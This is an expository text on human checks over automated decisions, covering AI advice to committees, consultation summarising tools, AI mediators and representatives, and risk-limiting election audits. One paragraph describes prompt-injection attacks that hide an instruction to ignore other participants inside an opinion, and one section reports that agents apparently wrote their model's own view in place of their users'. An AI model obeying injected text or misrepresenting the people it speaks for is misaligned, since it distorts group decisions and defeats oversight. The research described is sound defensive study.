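Giving each member a different program could remedy the problem of everyone seeing the same advice. Suppose five programs are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Members who each follow their own program three-quarters of the time would still each be right in 77.5 per cent of cases, but their errors would now be independent, and the majority would be right in 92.1 per cent.

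Programs with shared errors would bring less benefit. If the five gave a common answer on half of the applications and independent answers on the rest, the majority would be right 86.3 per cent of the time. The committee would do better with the programs than without them unless the five gave a common answer on more than about 73 per cent of applications.

Research on language models suggests that different models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If the questions had four options, random choice among the wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models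 had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

These results don't translate directly into a figure for the committee. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the committee needs to know how often they are wrong about the same applications, which the 60 per cent figure does not measure. Developers have also released many newer models since. But the findings suggest that a committee that picks the best model from each of five companies will get less variety than it might expect from five separate companies. Members who use their own AI assistants may get none, since different products can run on the same model.

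### When the systems agree

Consulting several systems also affects how each person treats the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI systems on 50 cases. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, read each system's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

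Three systems led to more accurate answers than one in the income task (73.7 against 70.6 per cent) and the dating task, but made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five systems were not significantly better than one in any of the three tasks.

Participants were much more likely to switch answers when the systems all agreed. In the income task with three systems, participants who disagreed with the majority switched 84 per cent of the time when the systems were unanimous and 44 per cent when one gave a different answer. Switching often helped, because unanimous systems were usually right. But when the systems were unanimously wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when one system differed. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, though fewer participants switched.

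Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cases. But the experiment illustrates how people can misread agreement. The three advisers were simple prediction programs called decision trees, all built from the same 500 past cases. When they agreed, participants could not know how much of the agreement came from the shared data. A committee member who puts the same question to three chatbots is in a similar position.

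### Software that takes part in the discussion

Other researchers have tried using software to improve the group's discussion rather than to recommend an answer. One aim is to bring out information that only some members have.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member received only some of the 30 facts about the cities. Together, the facts clearly favoured one city, but each member's share favoured another. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Members have to pool their information, because if they vote only on what they know, each will probably be wrong, and by the jury theorem, adding more such members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

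The groups had ten minutes to talk by text. Some had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, some had another participant as facilitator, and some had the language model GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator knew any of the facts. The AI posted every 90 seconds and often addressed quiet members by name.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help. All five members contributed a new fact in 61 per cent of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39 per cent of the unaided groups. But only 23 per cent of the AI-facilitated groups chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the unaided groups, though this difference could be due to chance.

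The groups often had the information they needed but did not use it. If the AI-facilitated groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups' choices were more strongly associated with what they said about the misleading favourite than with what they said about its rivals. A facilitator that also tallied the points might help more, although the instructions already asked it to keep track of pros and cons. A newer model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, might also facilitate better.

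Software can also present a dissenting view when a member is reluctant to. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups in South Korea, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus, and the instructions steered the junior towards a different option from the seniors'. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it.

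In half of the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view, and juniors were more satisfied with the outcome than they had been without the AI. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own to protect the junior. Juniors in these groups felt less safe expressing dissent than they had without the AI, rating their safety at 3.2 out of 7, down from 4.3. Some had hoped that the AI would give their views more weight, but saw the seniors ignore it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

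Across the experiment, the groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether dissent made decisions more accurate. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI. The result gives committees that want to protect independent views a reason to be cautious about passing a real member's objection through software, because colleagues may dismiss the objection more easily and the member loses the chance to defend it.

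### Voting before anyone sees the advice

Members can protect their independence more simply by recording their judgements before they see any advice, but this works only if those first judgements count towards the decision. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, all participants answered before seeing the advice, yet many still gave up correct answers when the systems agreed on a different one. A committee that asks for first impressions, shows the recommendation and then counts only the revised votes may lose most of the benefit.

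Suppose instead that the five members cast binding votes and the office consults the program only when they split three to two. At least four members are right in 52.8 per cent of cases. The vote splits three to two, in either direction, in another 44.1 per cent, and the program gets 80 per cent of those cases right. The committee is therefore right 88.1 per cent of the time (0.528 + 0.8 × 0.441 = 0.881). The same committee, using the same program, was right 80.5 per cent of the time when every member saw the advice before voting and followed it three-quarters of the time.

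The drawback is that software alone would then decide close votes, which often involve the applications where judgement matters most. In Germany, a public funder could not lawfully let software decide questions of scientific quality in this way. Under the GDPR, applicants in these close votes would have a good argument that the decision was solely automated, because the members' votes had cancelled out and the program had settled the result.

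Berger and colleagues examined an arrangement that gives a person the deciding vote. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated this procedure using the answers that people in the ten datasets had given without AI, and compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides.

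Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71 per cent of the time, whereas people who saw its advice directly accepted it in only 34 per cent of such cases. The procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. It also needed people with some skill. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all from a task about fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time.

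When the AI was wrong, though, separate judgement did 11.89 points worse than the usual arrangement. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 per cent of disagreements, slightly less often than chance. These people had not seen the AI's answer, so it could not have influenced them. The most likely explanation is that some cases, such as a harmless mole that looks like cancer, mislead both people and software.

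The 88.1 per cent in the calculation is therefore probably too high for the committee, because it assumes that the program's errors are independent of the members'. Giving the AI's answer the weight of a vote is also riskier if the software breaks down, as Allegheny's risk score did when its database queries returned zeros. On the pooled figures, separate judgement is better as long as the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time, but a serious fault could push the AI's accuracy below that without anyone noticing.

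### Advising only some members

The committee could also show the recommendation to one or two members and let the others judge without it. None of the experiments above tested this, but the assumptions of the worked example give a clear prediction.

| Members who see the advice | The majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 83.7% |
| One | 85.7% |
| Two | 85.3% |
| Three | 82.9% |
| Four | 81.3% |
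| All five | 80.5% |

When one or two members of a five-person group see the program's advice, the advice adds information to the vote but cannot determine the result on its own, because at least three members judge independently. Once three members see it, a single wrong recommendation can mislead a majority. The best number of advised members depends on the assumptions, and sharing the advice more widely would do less harm if members could recognise bad advice.

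This remedy is easy to apply, but discussion can undo it. If the advised member opens the meeting by announcing that the software gave a proposal 3 out of 10, all five members now know the advice. The committee would have to vote first and discuss afterwards, or accept that the advice will spread. If members hold different facts, as they did in the experiment about the three cities, voting first means that each member votes without the others' facts. The committee could avoid this by sharing facts in a meeting where no recommendation is presented, and then voting separately.

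### When shared advice helps

Shared advice is most useful when the program is more accurate than the committee's majority. Being more accurate than each member is not enough. In the worked example, where members follow the advice three-quarters of the time, showing it to everyone improves the vote only if the program is right more than 83.3 per cent of the time.

That threshold is much lower for a weaker committee. If each member were right 60 per cent of the time, their unaided majority would be right 68.3 per cent of the time, and the same program would raise this to 79.8 per cent. A smaller committee also has less accuracy to lose. Three members who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach 78.4 per cent unaided and 80.3 per cent with the advice, so the program helps them even though it harms a committee of five.

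Advice can also help when members would otherwise all make the same error. If every copy of an application lacks the same two publications, five members voting independently will all rely on an incomplete record, and a program that finds the missing papers will improve all five judgements. Members can check the papers for themselves, and they still have to decide how much weight to give them.

A foundation could test its committee on past applications, as it could test a single officer. But it would need to compare the majority's accuracy with and without the system's recommendation, because members can become more accurate individually while the majority becomes less accurate.

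## Automated mediators and representatives in public deliberation

When a government asks the whole country for its views, no official can talk to everyone who answers, so the answers have to be condensed before anyone can use them. Software can do this with varying amounts of help from the people who answered. It can summarise what they wrote, mediate by drafting statements for them to criticise and vote on, or represent them by writing opinions on their behalf.

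### Summarising a consultation

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read the responses and mark which themes each one mentions. The government's Incubator for AI has built Consult, a tool that uses a language model to do most of this work. Consult generates a list of themes for each question, which officials can edit before they approve it. It then assigns themes to every response, and officials can correct individual assignments.

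Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report on its first live test, a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked Consult's assignments and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. To give credit for partial matches, the evaluators also calculated an F1 score. It combines *P*, the share of the software's themes that the reviewer kept, with *R*, the share of the reviewer's final themes that the software had found:

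F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a response has two themes and Consult finds one of them without adding a wrong one, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The average score in Scotland was 0.76.

The evaluators care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, because policy advice usually follows the leading themes. When reviewers corrected the assignments, themes moved less than one place on average on four of the six questions and about 1.2 places on the other two. On the evaluators' example question, no theme moved more than one place, but the top two swapped. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

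A larger test used a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on disability benefits and employment support. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. They left Consult's themes unchanged 73 per cent of the time (F1 score 0.816), whereas two reviewers of the same response gave identical themes 65 per cent of the time (F1 score 0.710). The Incubator concluded that Consult's assignments were at least as good as those of a human process.

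That comparison favours the software because both reviewers began with Consult's themes and edited them. Consult matched a reviewer whenever that person changed nothing, but the two reviewers matched each other only if neither changed anything or both made the same change. If two people each edit a quarter of the responses in different ways, they will agree with Consult more often than with each other, whatever the quality of the original themes.

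Results from a separate tool suggest how much a head start of this kind might matter. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool's assignments with those of people who had not seen its output and those of people who had corrected it. The F1 score was 0.75 in the first comparison and 0.93 in the second. The two comparisons used different data, so the gap does not measure how much the tool influenced its reviewers, but 0.75 is the better guide to how closely it matches people who work independently.

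### Why omissions are hard to notice

If the software assigns a wrong theme to a response, the reviewer can compare the two on the screen and see that they do not match. A missing theme is harder to notice because there is no label to check. The reviewer has to read the response, recognise a point that the list does not cover and decide that it matters.

The Scottish reviewers could do this because they read every response. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so the software's omissions gave them more work than its false assignments. They also used the label "Other", for points outside the list, 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. In about a third of the cases where they added it, they were also removing the label "No reason given". Consult had treated these people as giving no reason for their view, and the reviewer disagreed. (Reviewers sometimes chose "Other"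 by mistake or to record general hostility, so not every use of the label was a missed theme.)

The reviewers later found most of the missing themes in a longer list that Consult had produced at the start. These themes were lost when the list was shortened, before anyone began checking individual responses.

A person who reads only the summary cannot discover a loss like this. Reading a random sample of responses might reveal it, as with Michigan's wrong fraud findings, but could easily miss a rare point. A sample of about 150 responses has a 95 per cent chance of including a point that 2 per cent of people made. The sample must contain about 3,000 responses to have the same chance of including a point that one person in a thousand made. A rare point can be the most useful one, for example if only a few islanders know that a new rule would close their only clinic.

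The Department for Transport uses this kind of calculation to decide how many responses its staff should read when they check the themes. In the blind test, the department's tool found only about three-quarters of the themes that human researchers had identified, which suggests that staff do need to read some responses.

### How much officials check

In Scotland, the median check by Consult's reviewers took 23 seconds. The reviewers said the tool had saved them a lot of time, but they hoped not to have to look at every response in future. They found approving the list of themes harder. Each round was as demanding as the last, and they feared that any mistake would be permanent.

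Think Digital Partners' *Scottish government debuts AI in public consultations* (2025) reports an assurance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the Incubator, that officials will always review both the themes and how responses are sorted into them. The Department for Transport treats checking the sorting as optional for its own tool and prefers to use staff time on the themes. This priority seems sensible, since a missing theme affects every response that raises it, while a sorting error affects only one response.

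"Always review" can mean very little in a large consultation. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so they could have read only a small part of the responses.

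The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, says it used the tool more narrowly, to help its staff find themes in answers to open questions. About 96 per cent of the 50,114 responses came through campaigns, and the Commission considered some of those separately. Its experts individually analysed the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities had sent outside the questionnaire. These documents were detailed and needed expert attention, but this meant organisations with policy staff could count on a human reader while members of the public could not.

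Members of the public also have little chance of spotting a mistake in how the software counted their own response. For instance, the Commission's summary reports that 19 per cent of answers to one question mentioned nationalisation, but someone who wrote about nationalisation cannot tell from this whether the software counted their response. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record of the tool from May 2025, lists no appeals process, on the grounds that Consult makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to the department running each consultation. DSIT also acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about whether officials will still properly read and consider all responses.

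Consult is not yet in general use. A September 2026 archived copy of the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* describes tests on a small number of live consultations and a wider launch planned for 2027.

### Mediating with the Habermas Machine

A mediator condenses people's views while they are still there to object. Tessler and colleagues introduced the best-known automated mediator, the Habermas Machine, in the journal *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. It works as follows:

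1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several candidate statements of the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines these predicted rankings, as if the members had voted, and passes on the statement that does best.
5. The members write critiques of it.
6. The software uses the opinions and critiques to draft and select a revised statement.
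7. The members vote on the result.

The members write, criticise and vote, but the third and fourth steps are fully automated. An error in either step can remove a good statement before anyone reads it. Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close their high street to cars, and the options are permanent closure, weekend closure and no closure. Two residents prefer permanent closure and two prefer no closure, but all four rank weekend closure second. The fifth ranks weekend closure first and permanent closure second. Weekend closure then beats each alternative head-to-head by three votes to two.

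If the model wrongly predicts that the fifth resident would put permanent closure first, permanent closure beats both alternatives by three to two, and the group receives a draft recommending it. The members can criticise this draft. The fifth resident may well propose weekend closure, and the revision could then restore the compromise. But nobody knows that the software had already written such a statement and discarded it.

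The main result of the 2024 experiments, as summarised in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), was that participants in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. They often rated its statements as clearer, more informative and more impartial, according to *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026). These ratings are good evidence that the software can write a statement people like, but not that the groups reached better decisions or that members would still support a statement once it required them to give something up.

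Later research has examined whether a participant could manipulate such a mediator. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the software in ordinary text, such as an opinion that ends by telling the model to ignore everyone else. A human mediator would probably ignore such an instruction. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulates these attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. He studies how their success varies with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric, and tests a defence that combines attack detection with further training of the model.

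Members know their own opinions, so they can notice when the mediator's draft leaves those opinions out, which respondents to a consultation usually cannot do. They are less able to judge whether the draft treats other members fairly, because the opinions are private. Members also have to keep reading and writing throughout the process, which limits how many people will take part.

### Representing people on Habermolt

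Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues launched for research, removes this demand on people's time by giving each user an AI agent that takes part in deliberations for them. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views (its "memory"). At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements that agents have proposed, and can propose one itself.

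The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that chooses the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. Deliberations have no rounds and can continue indefinitely. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking until that agent next reviews it. Until then, the site counts each of those users as having a middling opinion of a statement that neither they nor their agent has seen.

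Users can change anything their agent has produced, and the site then recalculates the result. Once a week, the site emails them one of their agent's recent actions to review. The emailed action is at level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, because the agent acts and then informs the user. The other actions are at level 8, because users see them only if they look. To choose which action to email, a second model compares the agent's contributions with the agent's notes and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This check can find an opinion that contradicts the notes, but not one that comes from misunderstanding the interview, because the notes will be wrong in the same way.

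When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 opinions per agent. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the site's data are not enough to distinguish these cases.

The agents may not have expressed their users' own views. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the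 agents were expressing the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. The comparison between notes and interviews included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may differ from those who don't.

The few users who complained often wanted their agent to be less emphatic. One changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting". The agents were probably emphatic partly because their instructions required a clear claim in the first sentence and forbade words such as "however". A user with mixed feelings would have come across as a firm supporter or opponent.

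When a user corrects an opinion their agent wrote, the correction usually updates the agent's notes and so affects what it writes later. Similar opinions in earlier deliberations stay as they were unless the user finds and changes each one, which takes more work the more the agent has done for them.

Low and colleagues also compared the site's method of choosing a statement with nine alternatives, in ten deliberations. The site's method chose the most representative statements, but two AI judges gave those statements average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale for how precisely they said what should happen. A score of 2 means a general direction, such as that AI systems should be transparent and accountable. The method that scored best for precision did worse on representativeness, because naming an institution or a deadline gives people something to oppose. AI judges also assessed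 representativeness, using the agents' notes and opinions, so the result does not show whether the users themselves would have recognised the statements as theirs.

### Predicting individuals and whole populations

Habermolt is one version of augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo proposed in 2018. In augmented democracy, software agents would learn citizens' preferences and express them on far more questions than people could vote on themselves. How well this works depends partly on whether the agents have to get each person's preferences right or only the total across everyone.

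Gudiño-Rosero's thesis includes a test that he, Grandi and Hidalgo first published in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices and personal characteristics of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and the next three about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

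The models mostly did better than a simple rule that people always prefer the proposals of the candidate on their side. But they were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one.

The results were better for the group as a whole. The researchers scored each policy by how often people chose it over an alternative, then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the scores from all 267 volunteers. Scores from a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for around 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predictions for other people from a model trained on this sample raised that to about 75 per cent. The gain was much smaller with a larger starting sample. The volunteers were not a representative sample of Brazilians, and the models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2,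 are now old.

A predicted total can be nearly right even when many individual predictions are wrong, if the errors on each side roughly cancel. Suppose that 450 of 1,000 residents support a proposal and 550 oppose it. A model that is right about 75 per cent of each side assigns the wrong view to 250 people, but it predicts 475 supporters and so still correctly predicts that the proposal fails.

If the model is right about 80 per cent of supporters but only 70 per cent of opponents, it predicts 525 supporters (360 actual supporters and 165 opponents misclassified as supporters), and the proposal passes. Its overall accuracy is almost the same, at 74.5 per cent. The differences between groups in the Brazilian data therefore matter more than one would expect from the overall accuracy.

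Newer models with more information also make mistakes. Ravi and colleagues had an AI system interview 90 Americans about the minimum wage and hiring policy. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's position from the transcript. Its predictions matched people's earlier survey answers 82 per cent of the time, although the interviews had covered the same topics.

Low and colleagues describe a test for digital representatives, proposed by Jarrett and colleagues (2025), that fits the second use. An agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have reached with that person present. This standard is sensible for a vote count, but an agent could meet it while attributing to someone an opinion they find offensive, as long as that opinion did not change the result.

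### What participants can reject

The table compares the arrangements from the point of view of a member of the public who takes part.

| | Summarising (Consult) | Mediating (Habermas Machine) | Representing (Habermolt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Writes a response | Writes an opinion, criticises drafts and votes | Answers an interview; may review the agent's work |
| Who can reject the output | Officials | The participants | The user can change their own agent's work, but not the group's statement directly |
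| What they need to know to do so | What the responses contain and the list leaves out | Their own view and what the draft says | That the agent has acted, and how its opinion differs from their own |
| If they stop attending | The themes stand as the software produced them | The group loses their critique and their vote | The agent continues without them |

In a consultation, a person harmed by an error depends on an official to notice it. A mediated group has the best protection because the people who can recognise an error can also reject the draft. Habermolt gives its users considerable power over their agents, but they have to remember to use it. When a user loses interest, their agent still looks like any other, whereas members of a mediated group may notice when someone drops out.

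### Whether people can delegate taking part

The case for AI representatives begins with the fact that few people take part in public deliberation now. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in which a democratic process can usually achieve only two of three goals: political equality, mass participation and good deliberation. A citizens' assembly, which brings together a representative sample of the public to discuss an issue at length, gives up mass participation. People who work nights or care for relatives seldom attend other public meetings, so without an AI representative, even an imperfect one, they may have no say.

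Software could also help people speak for themselves. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sharoff's argument that deliberation favours those who already know the right vocabulary. He suggests that AI could make official language easier to follow and help people turn their experience into arguments, but warns that it may introduce bias or false information.

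The objection is that a result belongs to a group because its members took part in reaching it. On this view, even a perfect prediction of their opinions would not replace their participation. In another chapter of the same handbook, Ahn and colleagues hold that democracy must remain a human practice of judgement, disagreement and responsibility.

One reason for this view is that people change their minds when they hear others. Low and colleagues accept that this is a central justification for deliberation and that Habermolt leaves most of it to the agents. It also makes Jarrett's test harder to apply, because what a group would have decided with someone present depends on how the discussion would have changed that person's mind, and an interview held beforehand cannot reveal that. The test works better for a simple vote on fixed preferences.

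Another reason is that people learn to deal with disagreement by practising it. Ravi and colleagues asked 44 students to draft policies that would win broad support among the Americans they had interviewed. All the students could see how predicted support changed as they revised their drafts, but only some could also hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their views. Those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more points of view. The study was small and relied partly on the students' own assessments, but it suggests that people gain something from hearing reasons that they do not get from a count of supporters. Users whose agents listen for them would miss this.

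A member of parliament has to defend decisions in public and can lose the next election, which is accountability in Bovens's sense. A Habermolt agent is accountable only to its user, and most users never correct it. This difference weakens the defence of delegation that voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives.

How much this matters depends on how the result is used. If a town council uses agents' opinions to choose topics for a public meeting, mistakes do little harm, because residents can still come and disagree. If it adopts the agents' statement as the residents' decision, people may be bound by a compromise that their agent accepted for them and they never read. In that case the objection does seem to mean that accuracy is not enough, and the council should at least let the residents themselves vote on the statement.

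Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a decision while giving the appearance of broad participation. An organiser could reduce this risk by publishing how many opinions people wrote themselves, how many they approved and how many they never opened. Without those figures, a council might report the 54 opinions on technical safety governance as the considered views of 54 residents, even though perhaps none of them had thought about the question.

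## Human checks on automated vote counting and signature matching

Most American voters mark a paper ballot and feed it into an optical scanner, which counts it. Nobody reviews the scanner's reading of each ballot, so that step is fully automated. Because ballots are secret, voters cannot look up how the scanner read theirs. They are still less exposed than Michigan's benefit claimants were, because the paper ballots remain after the count and people can use them to check the result without trusting the software.

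### Software independence

Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wack, a specialist at the US standards agency NIST, called a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome" (Rivest and Wack 2006). The software may still contain errors, but any error that changes the winner must leave evidence.

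*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) suggests testing a voting system by asking whether an attacker who could secretly replace any of its software could rig the election without fear of detection. With a touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory, they could. If the machine switched some votes from one candidate to the other, a recount would only add up the altered records.

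Rivest considers testing the machine beforehand a poor substitute for checking the results, and prefers the maxim "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Nobody can realistically find every error in a large program, and malicious code could run correctly during a test if someone sent it a signal that the election was not real.

A paper ballot makes this possible because the voter fills it in before the scanner handles it. If the scanner misreads enough ballots to change the winner, a hand count of the same ballots will show it. The hand count also supplies the right result, which Rivest calls strong software independence. A weakly independent system would expose the error but might leave the authorities to hold the election again. (Some cryptographic voting systems are also strongly independent.)

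Software independence concerns what people could check, whether or not they do. Rivest counts a scanner with paper ballots as software independent even if nobody audits the election, although he thinks there should always be an audit.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

A risk-limiting audit examines randomly chosen ballots until they give strong enough evidence that the reported winner won. If they never do, officials count every ballot by hand and the hand count decides the result. In the simplest kind, ballot polling, people look only at the paper and ignore what the machine recorded for each ballot. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, introduced the most widely used version, which works as follows for two candidates:

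1. Officials list every container of ballots and the number of ballots in it. This list is the ballot manifest.
2. They choose a risk limit, such as 5 per cent, and start a running value at 1.
3. They draw a ballot at random and read it.
4. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply the running value by 2*s*, where *s* is the winner's reported share of the vote. If it is for the loser, they multiply by 2(1 − *s*).
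5. They stop and confirm the result once the value reaches 1 divided by the risk limit. Otherwise they draw another ballot, or give up sampling and count everything by hand.

Suppose the machines report that the winner has 55 per cent of the vote. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the value by 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a 5 per cent risk limit, the audit ends when the value reaches 20. If the first two ballots are for the winner and the third is for the loser, the value goes from 1 to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.089. If every ballot drawn were for the winner, the audit would end after 32 ballots.

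Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2019), in *RAIRE*, give a formula for the number of ballots an audit should need if the reported share is right. When every ballot is for one of the two candidates and α is the risk limit, it becomes

[ln(1/α) + 0.5 ln(2*s*)] / [*s* ln(2*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln(2 − 2*s*)]

For *s* = 0.55 and α = 0.05, this is 3.043 / 0.00501, or about 608 ballots. The table shows results for other shares.

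| Winner's reported share | Lead in percentage points | Expected sample at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | about 153 |
| 55% | 10 | about 608 |
| 52.5% | 5 | about 2,400 |
| 51% | 2 | about 15,000 |
| 50.5% | 1 | about 60,000 |

The formula for the sample size does not include the number of ballots cast. Checking a 55 per cent win takes about 608 ballots in a city with 50,000 voters and in a state with 5 million. In a village with 600 voters, officials could count every ballot instead. The size of the lead matters far more, since halving it roughly quadruples the sample. Most statewide leads are large enough to keep the sample small. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample for 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots.

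These figures are averages, and the number of ballots an audit needs varies widely by chance. By the rules of thumb in *rlacalc*, an online calculator, a quarter of audits that average 608 ballots would finish within about 250, but one in ten would need more than 1,200. Officials who want to finish with a single draw therefore draw more ballots at the start. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) suggests drawing two to four times the average for a roughly 90 per cent chance of needing no second draw.

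### What the risk limit promises

Suppose the machines were wrong and the candidates really tied. A sampled ballot is equally likely to be for either of them, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. The running value goes up and down but does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is even smaller.

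With a risk limit of 5 per cent, if the reported winner did not win, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the audit will confirm the result anyway. If the audit does not confirm it, officials go on to a full hand count, which corrects the result. The risk limit does not measure how often reported results are wrong, so it does not mean that a confirmed winner has a 95 per cent chance of being the real one.

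The audit also does not confirm the exact totals, which Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, considers practically impossible to get right. A ballot-polling audit cannot even identify the ballots that the scanner misread, because nobody compares the scanner's reading of each ballot with a human's (Verified Voting, *Differences Between RLA Methods*, 2020).

The audit also depends on the paper ballots. If someone swaps a box of ballots beforehand, even careful auditors can confirm the wrong winner. Stark therefore requires a separate compliance audit to check that the ballots are a trustworthy record of the valid votes.

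Auditors usually have more power than people over the loop. They see few individual outputs, but they work before the result becomes final and can replace it. They are also committed in advance to a specific response if the evidence is weak. By contrast, a Michigan supervisor who had checked two fraud findings and found both wrong could still have let the software run.

### Methods that need fewer ballots

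BRAVO can perform badly when the machine count has the right winner but the wrong vote share. If the winner's reported share is 55 per cent and the true share is 52 per cent, the running value tends to fall, and officials will probably have to count every ballot by hand to confirm a correct result. Stark's ALPHA instead estimates the winner's share from the ballots already drawn and adjusts the multipliers as it goes. In some of his examples, it needs 100,000 times fewer ballots.

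Other improvements address the fact that officials prefer to draw hundreds or thousands of ballots at a time, whereas BRAVO is most efficient when they make a decision after every ballot. *MINERVA*, by Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, provides a rule for such rounds but requires officials to fix the size of each round in advance. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) removes that restriction. In one of its examples, the first round of 17,272 ballots falls one vote short of confirming the winner. Under MINERVA's usual schedule, officials would have to bring the total to 43,180, whereas under PROVIDENCE a total of 34,078 still gives them a 90 per cent chance of finishing.

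Audits can sample the fewest ballots when a person's reading of each sampled ballot is compared with the machine's record of the same ballot. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) puts the sample for a one-point lead in Connecticut at around 1,200 ballots, against the 60,000 or so that BRAVO would need. But a particular ballot can be hard to find. Scanners at polling places drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect privacy, so auditors may have to search the whole batch.

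Many places instead count whole batches by hand and compare the totals, which is simple but laborious. Auditing the same Connecticut contest this way would require more than 500,000 readings. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated over 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculates that his ONEAudit method would have needed about 1,300.

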